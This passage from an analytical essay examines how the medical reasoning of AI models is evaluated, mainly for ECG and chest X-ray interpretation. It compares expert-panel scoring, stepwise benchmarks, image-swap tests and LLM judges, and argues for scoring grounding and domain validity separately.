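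A perfect score doesn't mean perfect judgment either. The ten cardiologists would average 0.77 if each were scored against the whole panel. A model that always predicted the most popular answer would score 1 and appear to outperform the experts who set the standard.

*ER-Reason* (2025) adapted the test for language models. Emergency physicians wrote cases based on real emergency-room notes, each with three to five possible diagnoses. The evidence arrives in stages, from triage to the physician's evaluation to admission, so the test shows how a model revises its beliefs.

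The scoring, however, differs from the traditional method. Two senior physicians annotated each step, a third settled any disagreements, and the result was treated as the correct answer. This is cheaper than a large panel, but it hides how divided the experts were. If the test's designers picked three of the ten cardiologists at random, with the third deciding whenever the first two disagreed, there would be a 28% chance that the "correct" answer was not the panel's most popular one.

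### Rating evidence and reasoning separately

Shen and colleagues asked two physicians to compare explanations by MedGuideX and GPT-5.0 on 30 cases, without telling them which model wrote each explanation. The physicians saw the case and the true diagnosis. Each judged 20 cases, 10 of them shared, for a total of 40 judgments on each of four questions.

| Which response is better on... | MedGuideX | GPT-5.0 | Same |
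|---|---|---|---|
| Sticking to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Medically valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The first two questions correspond roughly to signal grounding and domain validity. Shen and colleagues report that MedGuideX won 85% of the comparisons on evidence, but this excludes ties, and the physicians saw no difference in half of the judgments. MedGuideX had its largest advantage in completeness, which fits both the recall result and the length of the explanations.

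The ten shared cases were meant to show how often the two physicians agreed, but the paper gives no agreement figure. It also reports that both models diagnosed all 30 cases correctly, so that the physicians would compare only the reasoning. But on its sample questionnaire page, one response gives the diagnosis as acute pancreatitis, while the reference diagnosis is hyperlipemic abdominal crisis, which mimics pancreatitis. If that page came from the study, some physicians may have preferred an explanation because its diagnosis was right.

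Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, had physicians rate individual steps. They compared DeepMedix-R1, their model for chest X-rays, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model they built it from. Four chest X-ray physicians worked in two groups, and both groups rated explanations for the same 210 samples. The form labeled the models only "model 1" and "model 2".

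The physicians marked whether each step was relevant to the correct answer and whether it accurately described the X-ray. The second mark, for correctness, tests grounding and requires looking at the image. The physicians then judged whether the whole explanation was complete and which model's explanation they preferred.

The last two columns of the table below are estimates calculated from the groups' published averages, on the assumption that "agreement" means the share of identical ratings.

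| Rating | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepMedix-R1 | Agreement between groups | Agreement expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant steps | 96.0% | 96.0% | 91.9% | 92% | 0 |
| Correct steps | 75.3% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 62% | 0.38 |
| Complete explanations | 77.3% | 85.9% | 74.5% | 67% | 0.22 |
| Preferred for describing the image | 22.9% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 64% | 0.37 |
| Preferred overall | 25.8% | 74.2% | 71.0% | 62% | 0.24 |

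The physicians preferred DeepMedix-R1 about three times as often as the other model, but its steps were no more likely to be correct. About a quarter of both models' steps misdescribed the X-ray, which preference ratings alone would not have shown. The form showed the correct answer next to each model's answer. DeepMedix-R1 was more accurate on the paper's other tests, so the physicians may have preferred its reasoning partly because it more often reached the correct answer.

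Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as relatively high, but most of it could be chance. The two groups would have reached the same 91.9% agreement on relevance if each had marked nearly every step as relevant without reading it. They also had different standards for completeness. One group called 62% of Qwen's explanations complete and the other 92%, a much larger difference than that between the two models.

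### When the majority is wrong

Asking more experts removes only the errors that they don't share. If three physicians are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if they all learned the same mistaken rule, the majority is no more accurate than any one of them. Such a rule can start when readers treat a tentative explanation as certain, as some did with shaken baby syndrome.

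For the same reason, a judge can agree closely with experts and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, reasoning scores from a jury of language models had a correlation of 0.66 with the first expert panel's scores, compared with 0.31 for a second human panel. This suggests that the jury could stand in for the first panel, though the human figure comes from only 30 cases. Showing that the first panel was right would take evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy or the patient's later outcome.

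Agreement scores also penalize unusual arguments. One of Shen and colleagues' cases involves a 52-year-old woman with an unrepaired heart defect and a sudden loss of blood supply to part of her kidney. The reference diagnosis is infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining that can send infected clots to other organs. GPT-5.0 instead attributed the loss of blood supply to an ordinary clot from a vein that had crossed the defect and bypassed the lungs. Its argument was based on her having no fever, a normal white cell count and none of the classic outward signs of endocarditis, all stated in the case description.

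The conclusion was wrong according to the reference, but the argument looks defensible on the evidence given. Reasoning recall would credit only the reasons it shared with the case report. A rubric might include a mark for considering endocarditis, but it would have none for the clot unless a physician had thought to add it. On a question with the same 6, 3 and 1 split, an answer that matched one expert's would score 0.17, even if that expert was the only one who specialised in heart defects, and an answer that matched no expert's would score zero.

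All three methods test whether experts would have said the same thing, but ten cardiologists might all accept an argument that none of them would have written. A fairer test of an unusual argument is to show it to several experts along with the case, ask each separately whether the inference is acceptable, and publish how their answers split.

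## Testing each reasoning step with the earlier steps supplied

When a model gets a diagnosis wrong, its explanation often doesn't show which step failed. Suppose a model answers "sinus rhythm" for a patient with atrial fibrillation. It may have misread the RR intervals as regular, or read them correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. A researcher can add to the prompt that the intervals are irregularly irregular and that there are no distinct P waves, then ask for the diagnosis again. If the model still answers "sinus rhythm", misreading can't be the cause, because the model no longer needs to read the recording. If it switches to atrial fibrillation, the original error was probably a misreading.

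Deduction can't make this distinction, because one misread finding can lower the score of a sound inference. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) describes how such errors spread in models that reason about medical images. Once a model has written down a doubtful observation, its later reasoning may depend more on that text than on the image. Supplying the correct text at each step stops the error from spreading. (CoT-Mediate does the reverse, putting a false detail into a model's reasoning to see whether the answer follows it.)

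### Chest X-rays

*CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind for chest X-rays. It has 12 tasks with 100 X-rays each. Eight tasks cover findings, such as an enlarged heart, and four check image quality.

Software provides the correct answers by outlining the organs, measuring them and applying a threshold. To check for an enlarged heart, it divides the greatest width of the heart by the width of the chest. On an X-ray taken from back to front, the heart counts as enlarged if this ratio is above 0.5. A heart 780 pixels wide in a chest 1,500 pixels wide has a ratio of 0.52, so it counts as enlarged.

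The model can answer the diagnostic question or say "I don't know". If it answers, it then has to choose the criterion it used, pick out the relevant structures, choose the range that contains the measurement, and give a final decision. One wrong answer ends the sequence. If it says "I don't know", it still has to pick out the structures, but the researchers then guide it by supplying labelled landmarks, their coordinates, instructions for the calculation and, finally, the threshold.

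Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the ten models, completed 17.03% of the unguided sequences and 55.81% of the guided ones. The guidance probably helped, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The guided sequence is shorter and leaves out choosing the criterion. It also covers different X-rays, those on which the model had declined to answer or had rejected an expert-defined criterion.

After a model completed a guided sequence, Lee and colleagues gave it a new X-ray without guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed none of the unguided sequences, and the best model completed about 6%. Lee and colleagues conclude that most models can't transfer what they were shown. However, they chose the new X-rays from cases the same model had already failed or declined, which made the test harder than one with randomly chosen X-rays.

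Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use a cleaner design in *CheXpercept*, a later chest X-ray benchmark, where they run the same questions in two settings. In the "End-to-End" setting, every stage after a failure counts as wrong. In the "Oracle-Passed" setting, they replace each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one before asking the next question. Since the X-rays and questions are the same, any difference between a stage's two scores must come from earlier errors.

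Replacing a model's answer with the correct one makes the correct answer look like the model's own. That may matter, because in CoT-Mediate, LLaVA-Med followed text much more often when it replaced the model's own reasoning. A model might rely less on the same finding if it came from a doctor's note.

### Four steps for each ECG finding

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, by Oh, Chung and colleagues, applies the idea to ECGs. Its software marks the waves in each lead, measures them, and converts the measurements into findings. For example, a PR interval above 200 milliseconds in most beats becomes "prolonged PR interval". Logic diagrams specify which combinations of findings establish each of 17 diagnoses, which do not include atrial fibrillation. The researchers based the diagrams on published guidelines, and three board-certified internal medicine specialists validated them.

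On a public test set, the software found essentially every QRS complex. But the scoring accepted any boundary within 150 milliseconds of the expert's, and a normal QRS complex lasts only 80 to 100 milliseconds. The result doesn't show that the software can tell a duration of 115 milliseconds from one of 125. Better evidence is that two physicians, answering the benchmark's questions without seeing the software's output, chose the same measurement range as the software 93% to 100% of the time. Some of these ranges are only 10 milliseconds wide.

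The benchmark has 6,443 cases from two public ECG collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. Each case begins with a yes-or-no question about one diagnosis. Whatever the model answers, it then goes through four steps for each finding on the relevant path:

1. **Choose the criterion.** The model selects something that a doctor should check for this diagnosis, such as the QRS duration.
2. **Identify the finding.** It says whether the finding is present in this recording.
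3. **Locate and measure it.** Depending on the finding, it picks the leads that show it, a stretch of the recording that contains it, or the range that its measurement falls in.
4. **Decide.** It answers "yes" or "no" to the diagnosis, or says that further findings are required.

Oh and colleagues report four main scores:

- *Initial Diagnosis Accuracy* is the share of correct answers to the opening question.
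- *Completion* is the share of cases in which the model answers every later question correctly. A softer version forgives a wrong decision if the correct answer was that further findings are required.
- *Depth* is the average number of steps that the model completes for each finding, from 0 to 4. If locating and measuring involves several questions, each earns an equal fraction of a point. After an error, the researchers supply the correct answers for that finding and move on to the next.
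- *GT-Reasoning-Based Diagnosis Accuracy* is the share of correct final decisions when the researchers supply all the correct reasoning before that decision. ("GT" stands for ground truth.)

The worked example is a recording with complete left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left ventricle. In this example, the diagnosis requires four findings. One concerns the S wave, a dip just after the R wave, and two concern the lateral leads, which view the heart from its left side.

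| Finding | Criterion | Identify | Locate and measure | Decide | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide QRS complex | Correct | Correct | Right place, wrong duration | Not reached | 2.5 |
| Dominant S waves in V1 and V2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | 4 |
| Upright QRS complex with no Q wave in the lateral leads | Correct | Wrong | Not reached | Not reached | 1 |
| Notched R waves in the lateral leads | Correct | Correct | Wrong leads | Not reached | 2 |

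Depth is (2.5 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 2.375. Completion is 0 because the model chose the wrong QRS duration for the first finding. The average also doesn't show that the model made errors locating or measuring two of the findings, wrongly called a third absent, and made no errors on the other.

### Where models and physicians go wrong

Of the 19 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest strict Completion on PTB-XL (6.84%), and ECG-R1-RL, a version of ECG-R1 trained with reinforcement learning, had the highest on MIMIC-IV-ECG (6.07%). Under the softer rule, Gemini's PTB-XL score was 11.28%. Random answers scored about 0.2% under the strict rule.

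The two physicians, a general practitioner and an internal medicine specialist, answered the questions for 147 cases, one for each reasoning path in each collection. Their strict Completion scores ranged from 51% to 76%, while three models tested on the same cases scored between 3% and 8%. Neither physician was a cardiologist, so a cardiologist might score higher.

Like the strict threshold in Perception, strict Completion exaggerates differences in accuracy. A case has about 11 questions on average. If they were independent, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly would complete 72% of cases, and one that answers 80% correctly would complete 9%. The accuracies for individual steps are therefore more informative. In each cell below, the first number is for PTB-XL and the second is for MIMIC-IV-ECG.

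| Step | Gemini 3 Flash | General practitioner | Internal medicine specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the criterion | 96.2% / 98.4% | 100% / 98.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Identify the finding | 61.0% / 59.5% | 89.6% / 87.0% | 93.4% / 98.4% |
| Pick the leads | 68.3% / 68.3% | 97.6% / 92.7% | 100% / 97.6% |
| Pick the stretch of recording | 53.3% / 50.9% | 100% / 99.4% | 99.4% / 96.4% |
| Pick the measurement range | 36.4% / 54.6% | 95.3% / 92.6% | 100% / 97.2% |
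| Decide | 67.0% / 68.1% | 86.8% / 88.1% | 92.3% / 95.7% |

Gemini's main weakness was reading the ECG. It nearly always gave the right criteria, but it identified findings correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing "yes" or "no".

The models built for ECGs did worse on the detailed questions. GEM and ECG-R1-RL picked the right measurement range 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five ranges. Yet on the full benchmark, they answered 76% to 86% of the opening questions correctly. They may recognise an overall pattern without measuring its parts, as many ordinary classifiers do. Or they may detect the findings internally but be unable to answer such unfamiliar questions about them. ECG-R1-RL had also trained on data from both collections, which probably helped it with the opening question.

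The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to cause these failures. When Oh and colleagues had three models give times and measurements in their own words, Completion fell slightly. For example, Gemini's strict score on PTB-XL fell from 6.84% to 6.32%.

### The last decision

Some models were far more accurate when given the correct earlier steps. Hulu-Med 32B, an open medical model, answered 57.13% of the opening questions on PTB-XL correctly, but made the correct final decision 99.29% of the time when it had all the earlier steps. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the figures were 51.56% and 97.02%. The model could evidently connect findings to a diagnosis when the findings were supplied as text.

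Gemini 3 Flash didn't need the ECG recording to make the final decision. Given the correct reasoning for the earlier steps, it scored 91.96% on PTB-XL with the recording and 93.29% without it. The final decision therefore tests reasoning from text. This is useful for measuring domain validity because misreading the recording can't lower the score, but a high score doesn't show that the model can read an ECG.

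It may not show much medical knowledge either. The supplied text covers the right criteria in the right order, and the chain stops once the findings settle the diagnosis. In the bundle branch block example, a model could answer "yes" just because the last finding is present, and it could answer "no" if the chain had ended with an absent finding. A model that followed this rule without knowing what bundle branch block is might do well on many of the diagnoses.

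In another experiment, Oh and colleagues supplied only some of the findings and asked four models for a yes-or-no diagnosis. All four did well with the full set. With a quarter of the findings or fewer, Hulu-Med 32B was right 54.07% of the time on PTB-XL, almost the same as the 53.63% it scored on those cases with no findings. The researchers take this as confirmation that the findings carry real diagnostic information. The findings probably do, but the results also fit the simple rule, because the deciding finding comes last. A harder test would list the findings in random order, add some irrelevant ones, and ask the model to choose among several diagnoses.

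ECG-R1-RL had the opposite result from Hulu-Med. Its accuracy on PTB-XL fell from 85.86% on the opening question to 22.60% with the correct reasoning supplied. Random answers scored 33.70%, so the model must have systematically chosen a wrong option. It often answered that it needed more findings when it already had all of them. When the researchers supplied the full set of findings and allowed only "yes" or "no", it was right about 90% of the time.

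Much of the low score therefore seems to reflect the answer format. Oh and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow range of instructions left the model unable to interpret the unfamiliar option. They caution that only a controlled test of different prompts could show how much of the gap is due to the option's wording. The low score still helps show how the model might behave in use, because a model that keeps asking for more evidence isn't much help to a doctor. But it shouldn't count as evidence that the model can't connect findings to diagnoses.

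### Taking away the ECG or swapping it

To find out how much the models relied on the recording, Oh and colleagues repeated the benchmark with no ECG and with an ECG from a case with a different diagnosis. These are the PTB-XL results:

| Model | Score | Correct ECG | No ECG | Another case's ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Initial accuracy | 84.40% | 55.35% | 54.90% |
| GEM | Depth | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
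| ECG-R1-RL | Initial accuracy | 85.86% | 50.06% | 54.15% |
| ECG-R1-RL | Depth | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Initial accuracy | 63.72% | 55.12% | 55.54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Depth | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

Initial accuracy fell to about chance in both conditions, so the models had been using the ECG for their first diagnosis. GEM's score without an ECG, 55.35%, equals the share of PTB-XL cases in which the correct answer is "no" (1,707 of 3,084). Its score on MIMIC-IV-ECG also equals the share of "no" cases in that dataset, which suggests that GEM answered "no" every time.

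Even a perfect reader would score near 50% with swapped ECGs, because it would usually find no sign of the disease in the other recording and answer "no", which is right for about half the cases. Chance-level accuracy on this test therefore doesn't rule out careful reading.

Depth fell much less, keeping between 72% and 91% of its original value across both collections. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use the ECG for a global impression and get little benefit from it when locating or measuring something.

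That is probably right, but Depth makes the effect look stronger than it is. One of its four points is for choosing the criterion, which doesn't require an ECG. If we subtract the models' accuracy on that step in the physicians' subset, the rest of Depth without an ECG is about 58% of its original value for GEM, 70% for ECG-R1-RL and 82% for Gemini. These estimates are rough because they apply accuracies from a small subset to the full collection. The supplied answers may also contain clues. If they confirm that the QRS complex is wide and the questions about left bundle branch block continue, a model might reasonably guess that the next finding is present.

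A case can count toward Completion even when the model is given another patient's ECG. Gemini completed 5.35% of the PTB-XL cases with the wrong ECG, compared with 6.84% with the right one. Some of these completions may be legitimate, because the other patient's ECG can also lack the finding in question. Still, a complete chain of correct answers doesn't prove that a model used the patient's own recording.

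In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) chose their swaps more carefully. They asked models to predict outcomes for emergency patients from the written record and an ECG image. They then swapped in an ECG from a patient with a different outcome, so a model that relied on the ECG should do worse. They call it *ECG neglect* when a model does no better with the correct ECG than with a swapped one or none at all, and *ECG confusion* when it does better with the correct ECG than with none, but no better than with a swapped one.

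The four models that Liang and colleagues tested without further training did not consistently benefit from the correct ECG. When predicting admission to intensive care, all four scored slightly lower with the correct ECG than with a swapped one. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, in several ways. The table gives its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients who were admitted and on those who were not, where guessing scores 50%).

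| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Correct ECG | Swapped ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Training to prefer the correct ECG | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |

The most accurate version hardly used the ECG. Training that rewarded the model for distinguishing the correct ECG from a swapped one created a 16.5-point gap, but the resulting model was less accurate than the LoRA version given no ECG. Ignoring the ECG may also be reasonable if the written record already contains most of the useful information. Ignoring it is a more serious problem in diagnosis, where the explanation is presented as a description of the recording.

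### How to ask when the image is missing

The wording of the question affects what a no-image test measures. *MIRAGE* compared two wordings with GPT-5.1. The researchers either asked about an image as if they had supplied it, or told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On most categories of question, the model scored lower when asked to guess. Testers who tell a model that the image is missing can therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without it.

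The same researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose several types of medical image, including an ECG, without supplying any images. They repeated each request 200 times. The model named diseases more often than it called the image normal or declined to diagnose, and its common answers included a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. GEM seems to have done the opposite on the ECG benchmark, though the benchmark's question allowed a simple "no".

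*ECG-LLM* (2026), which presents another language model for interpreting ECGs, reports better behaviour. Without an ECG, the model produced a request for the missing tracing instead of a diagnosis. When the researchers replaced the ECG with random noise, its output stopped making clinical sense. These checks were informal, and noise is an easier test than another patient's ECG. A model could react to noise because it looks nothing like an ECG and still fail to detect that a normal-looking recording belongs to someone else.

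Researchers can also use the no-image test to clean up a benchmark. *MIRAGE* introduces B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. On one of them, a microscopy test with five answer options, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the remaining set is biased against the models. The paper recommends using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

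### Borderline cases and shortcuts

The ECG cases are cleaner than those in a hospital. Oh and colleagues kept only recordings whose original label matched their software's, and removed noisy recordings, patients with several overlapping conditions, and measurements close to a threshold, such as a PR interval of 205 milliseconds. They call the benchmark a test of minimum competence. The exclusions make the models' low scores more worrying, because these should be the easy cases. But a model that passed could still be overconfident about borderline measurements, and the physicians' scores might also fall on the excluded cases.

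A cardiologist who sees one clear sign may make the diagnosis without checking every other criterion, and the benchmark penalises a model for doing the same. The softer version of Completion removes the penalty only for deciding early, and the model must still answer every question about the remaining findings. Such shortcuts can't explain most of the gap, because the physicians took the same test and did far better. They also don't excuse saying that a finding is absent when it is present.

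A more basic limitation is that these questions test what a model can do when guided through the steps, not how it reached its own diagnosis. Lee and colleagues reason that a model that used a criterion should be able to point to the relevant anatomy. But being able to point to the anatomy doesn't show that the model used the criterion, and testing that still requires changing the input.

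## One combined score or two separate scores

An explanation can get one overall score for grounding and domain validity, or a separate score for each. A single score can hide which of the two failed, as two of Xu and colleagues' examples show. Claude Opus 4.5 supported a correct diagnosis of a heart attack with deep Q waves that weren't there, and OpenTSLM identified inverted T waves but missed the left ventricular hypertrophy they pointed to. If half the marks were for true findings and half for sound inference, both explanations would get about 50%.

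### Different failures need different repairs

Claude's explanation already correctly linked deep Q waves to heart attacks, so more cardiology training wouldn't fix it and might even give the model more textbook findings to invent. A developer would do better to improve how the model reads the tracing, for example by putting measurements from a segmentation algorithm in the prompt. More accurate measurements wouldn't have helped OpenTSLM, because the T waves really were inverted, but giving it the published criteria for hypertrophy might have.

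Two sets of training data for ECG models illustrate these repairs. *GEM* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write about 30,000 training explanations from measurements of the recordings, including the duration of each QRS complex in each lead. This ties the explanations to the signal, but GPT-4o still has to supply much of the medical reasoning. *ECG-R1* reports basic mistakes in the results, such as confusing low voltage in the limb leads with the voltage criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy. It therefore keeps the same kind of measurements and adds diagnostic thresholds and a fixed order of steps from an ECG textbook.

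Xu and colleagues treat their two examples as typical of the models, but their averages only weakly support this. Across the four tasks, mean Global Accuracy was 0.58 for OpenTSLM and 0.56 for Claude with plots, so they stated true findings about equally often. Claude had the higher mean Precision@5, at 0.22 against 0.13, but it also diagnosed more recordings correctly, and correct diagnoses raise the Deduction score because it uses the true label. The examples show that both kinds of failure happen, but they don't show that each is characteristic of one model.

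### Correlations with accuracy

Xu and colleagues also compared each score with the accuracy of the models' final answers. The correlation was 0.70 for Deduction and 0.18 for Perception. They conclude that a model can classify ECGs well without reading the signal correctly, but none of the models they tested classified well, and the highest accuracy on any task was 39%.

The 0.70 comes partly from this true-label scoring, because a correct diagnosis tends to raise both numbers. Xu and colleagues observe that Deduction is almost always wrong when the diagnosis is wrong, and suggest that the models may have memorised pairs of texts and diagnoses. The scoring rule would produce the same pattern even without memorisation.

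The 0.18 is fragile for a different reason. If we leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro and recalculate the correlations from the published averages, with one data point for each model on each task, we get exactly 0.70 and 0.18. Adding Gemini's four data points raises them to 0.88 and 0.50. Xu and colleagues may have calculated the correlations before they added Gemini. The 16 data points without Gemini are also too few for a precise estimate. If we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Perception correlation runs from about −0.35 to 0.62.

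These correlations are also between averages, so they can't show whether a particular model is right more often when the findings in its explanation are true, which a doctor reading one explanation would want to know. The difference in repairs is therefore a much stronger reason for separate scores than these correlations are.

### Grading three parts of each answer

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early medical study that graded the parts of an explanation separately. Jin, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted it to write three sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning. Nine physicians, each covering one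 specialty, marked every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians when they couldn't look anything up. But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. Among all its correct answers, 27.2% had a flawed image description, 12.4% had flawed reasoning and 8.9% had flawed medical knowledge. A single rate of flawed explanations would not have shown that misreading the image was the most common problem.

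Even explanations for correct answers could be flawed in quite different ways. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but didn't attribute two skin lesions, shown from different angles, to the same disease. In another, it gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, an eye sign that resembles the correct answer but has a very different cause.

Using three sections also splits domain validity into recalling a rule and applying it. That would be useful for OpenTSLM, whose explanation doesn't show whether the model lacked the rule connecting inverted T waves with hypertrophy or failed to apply it.

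The exact percentages are uncertain because the main results depend on one physician per question. When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, agreement was lowest for the image descriptions, the section with the most reported flaws (kappa was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for the knowledge and 0.70 for the reasoning). Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some.

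In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions instead of grading the parts of each answer. They trained a classifier to label medical questions as knowledge-heavy or reasoning-heavy. Across 11 benchmarks, it labelled only 32.8% as reasoning-heavy. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical language model, answered 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions correctly and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones.

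These labels help show what a benchmark contains, but they don't show what went wrong in a particular answer. One reasoning-heavy question asks for the best treatment for a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and has contracted pupils and wheezing. A model could fail because it lacks the relevant fact about those signs or because it doesn't put the signs together, and the question's label would be the same either way.

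The labels also partly reflect question length. A rule that used only the number of words in a question matched the expert labels 72% of the time, compared with 81% for the classifier. Some of the gap in HuatuoGPT-o1's scores may therefore come from longer questions being harder.

### A judge that never sees the ECG

The main alternative to testing each part is to have an LLM judge grade the whole explanation. Lan and colleagues introduced an evaluation of this kind, and ECG-R1 used the same rubric and test set with a different judge. The judge gives seven scores, for the accuracy of the diagnosis, the completeness of the analysis, its relevance, the evidence from particular leads, grounding in ECG features, evidence-based reasoning, and resemblance to a clinician's process.

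The judge gives all seven scores after one reading, and their criteria overlap, so the scores are not fully separate. An explanation gets full marks for diagnosis only if it supports the diagnosis with ECG features, and full marks for grounding only if it links those features to the diagnosis.

In practice, the grounding and reasoning scores can be almost perfectly correlated. Their correlation is above 0.99 across the 17 models in *ECG-R1*'s main results, and still 0.98 without GEM and the two versions of ECG-R1, which scored much higher than the rest. For comparison, the correlation between Global Accuracy and Precision@5 across Xu and colleagues' 20 averages is 0.52. Better models may be better at both grounding and reasoning, but a judge that based both scores on one overall assessment would produce the same result.

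The judge's prompt contains the explanation and a reference interpretation, but not the recording. The judge can therefore check whether the diagnosis matches the reference and whether the argument is coherent. It can also detect some false findings, such as when the explanation gives a PR interval of 160 milliseconds and the reference gives 214.

The judge can't check a finding that the reference doesn't mention. Suppose the reference for a heart attack describes only ST elevation, and a model's explanation adds deep Q waves. The Q waves fit the diagnosis, so the judge may well accept them even if they aren't in the recording.

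*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* argues that this kind of judge can assess whether an explanation is plausible and fluent but can't verify that it is grounded. It adds that language models also write the reference explanations, so a high score may mostly reward imitation of their style. The first claim is slightly too strong, because a reference based on measurements carries some information about the recording. But the judge can't correct mistakes or fill in omissions in the reference.

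The choice of judge also matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the training explanations for ECG-R1 and then graded ECG-R1's output. When the researchers repeated the grading with GLM-5, some of ECG-R1's advantages over GEM disappeared:

| Score | Judge | ECG-R1 | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from particular leads | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.81 | 4.41 |
| Evidence from particular leads | GLM-5 | 4.66 | 4.87 |
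| Completeness | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.51 | 4.25 |
| Completeness | GLM-5 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Grounding in ECG features | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.57 | 65.34 |
| Grounding in ECG features | GLM-5 | 86.96 | 74.23 |

ECG-R1 still scored clearly higher on grounding with both judges. Their scores differ on which model gives better evidence from particular ECG leads, and neither judge has access to the leads to check which is right.

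Human ratings of the same kinds of model show why it helps to ask separate questions. Four cardiologists rated explanations for 100 cases on several five-point scales. PULSE, another ECG model, scored slightly higher than GEM for avoiding medical errors (3.97 against 3.89) but much lower for reasoning quality (3.34 against 4.03). The DeepSeek judge had scored PULSE about 24 points out of 100 lower than GEM on both grounding and reasoning.

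The ECG-R1 paper suggests that PULSE made fewer errors because its answers were short. A rubric that gives higher grounding scores for citing more features would not reflect that advantage. The 0.08 difference in the cardiologists' error ratings could easily be chance, but it does not support a large gap in GEM's favour.

A judge that reads the whole explanation can still detect contradictions, irrelevant padding and important omissions, none of which Perception penalises. To make it a better test of grounding, researchers could add measurements of the recording to its prompt. They could also test the judge by giving it an explanation written for a different patient with the same diagnosis. If the grounding score hardly fell, the judge would be rewarding descriptions of a typical case, whether or not they matched the recording.

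### Objections to separate scores

One objection to separate scores is that experts reason while they look. A cardiologist's knowledge determines where she looks, and many of her findings already contain a medical judgment. "Within normal limits" depends on the patient's age, and "pathologic Q wave" depends on a threshold. Under the protocol behind ECG-R1's training data, a Q wave is pathologic if it lasts more than 0.03 seconds or is deeper than 0.1 millivolts.

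An evaluator can often split such a finding into a claim about the recording ("the Q wave lasts 0.04 seconds") and a claim about medicine ("a Q wave that long is pathologic"). This works even if the cardiologist made both judgments at a glance, because the evaluator is scoring what she wrote, not how she saw it.

The objection does show that a low score may not reveal why a model failed. A model might fail to report missing P waves because it didn't detect their absence or because it had no reason to look for them. The stepwise tests can help distinguish these causes by supplying the criteria or the findings.

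Another objection is that the two scores will fall together, because a model that misreads the rhythm will probably also give the wrong diagnosis. Scoring the inference against the model's own diagnosis instead of the true label avoids this.

The GPT-4V study suggests that people can judge a model's reasoning separately from the findings it is based on. Its percentages correspond to 46 correct answers with flawed image descriptions and 21 with flawed reasoning. The physicians therefore accepted the reasoning in at least 25 of the answers with flawed descriptions, although under the grading guidelines the reasoning was supposed to be supported by the image.

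Separate scores are useful even though a hospital has to make one decision about whether to use a model, which is the most practical objection to them. A single score fixes in advance how much a false finding matters compared with a bad inference, and that depends on how the hospital will use the model. A cardiologist who checks every tracing can catch many false findings, but nobody will catch them if the software sends its explanations directly to patients.

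Reporting separate scores preserves information that a combined score loses, and a hospital can still combine them if it wants a single number. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as scores of 0.6 and 0.6. T-FIX has this problem, because an explanation with an invented blood pressure can get the same score as one that is merely vague. Setting a minimum for each score would prevent good textbook knowledge from offsetting invented findings.

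With separate scores, researchers have to validate two tests instead of one, and a developer can advertise whichever result looks better. I think separate scores are still worth using for a medical model, provided that the developer has to publish both results.

### How many explanations pass both tests

Publishing two averages is still not enough, because a doctor needs explanations that are both grounded and valid in the domain. If 60% of a model's explanations pass a test of grounding and 60% pass a test of domain validity, the averages don't show how many pass both.

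Let a be the share that passes the first test, b the share that passes the second, and j the share that passes both. The explanations that pass both are a subset of those that pass each one, so j can't be larger than a or b. The share that passes at least one test is a + b − j, because adding a and b counts the explanations that pass both twice. That share can't exceed 1, so j must be at least a + b − 1. It also can't be negative. Therefore:

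max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b)

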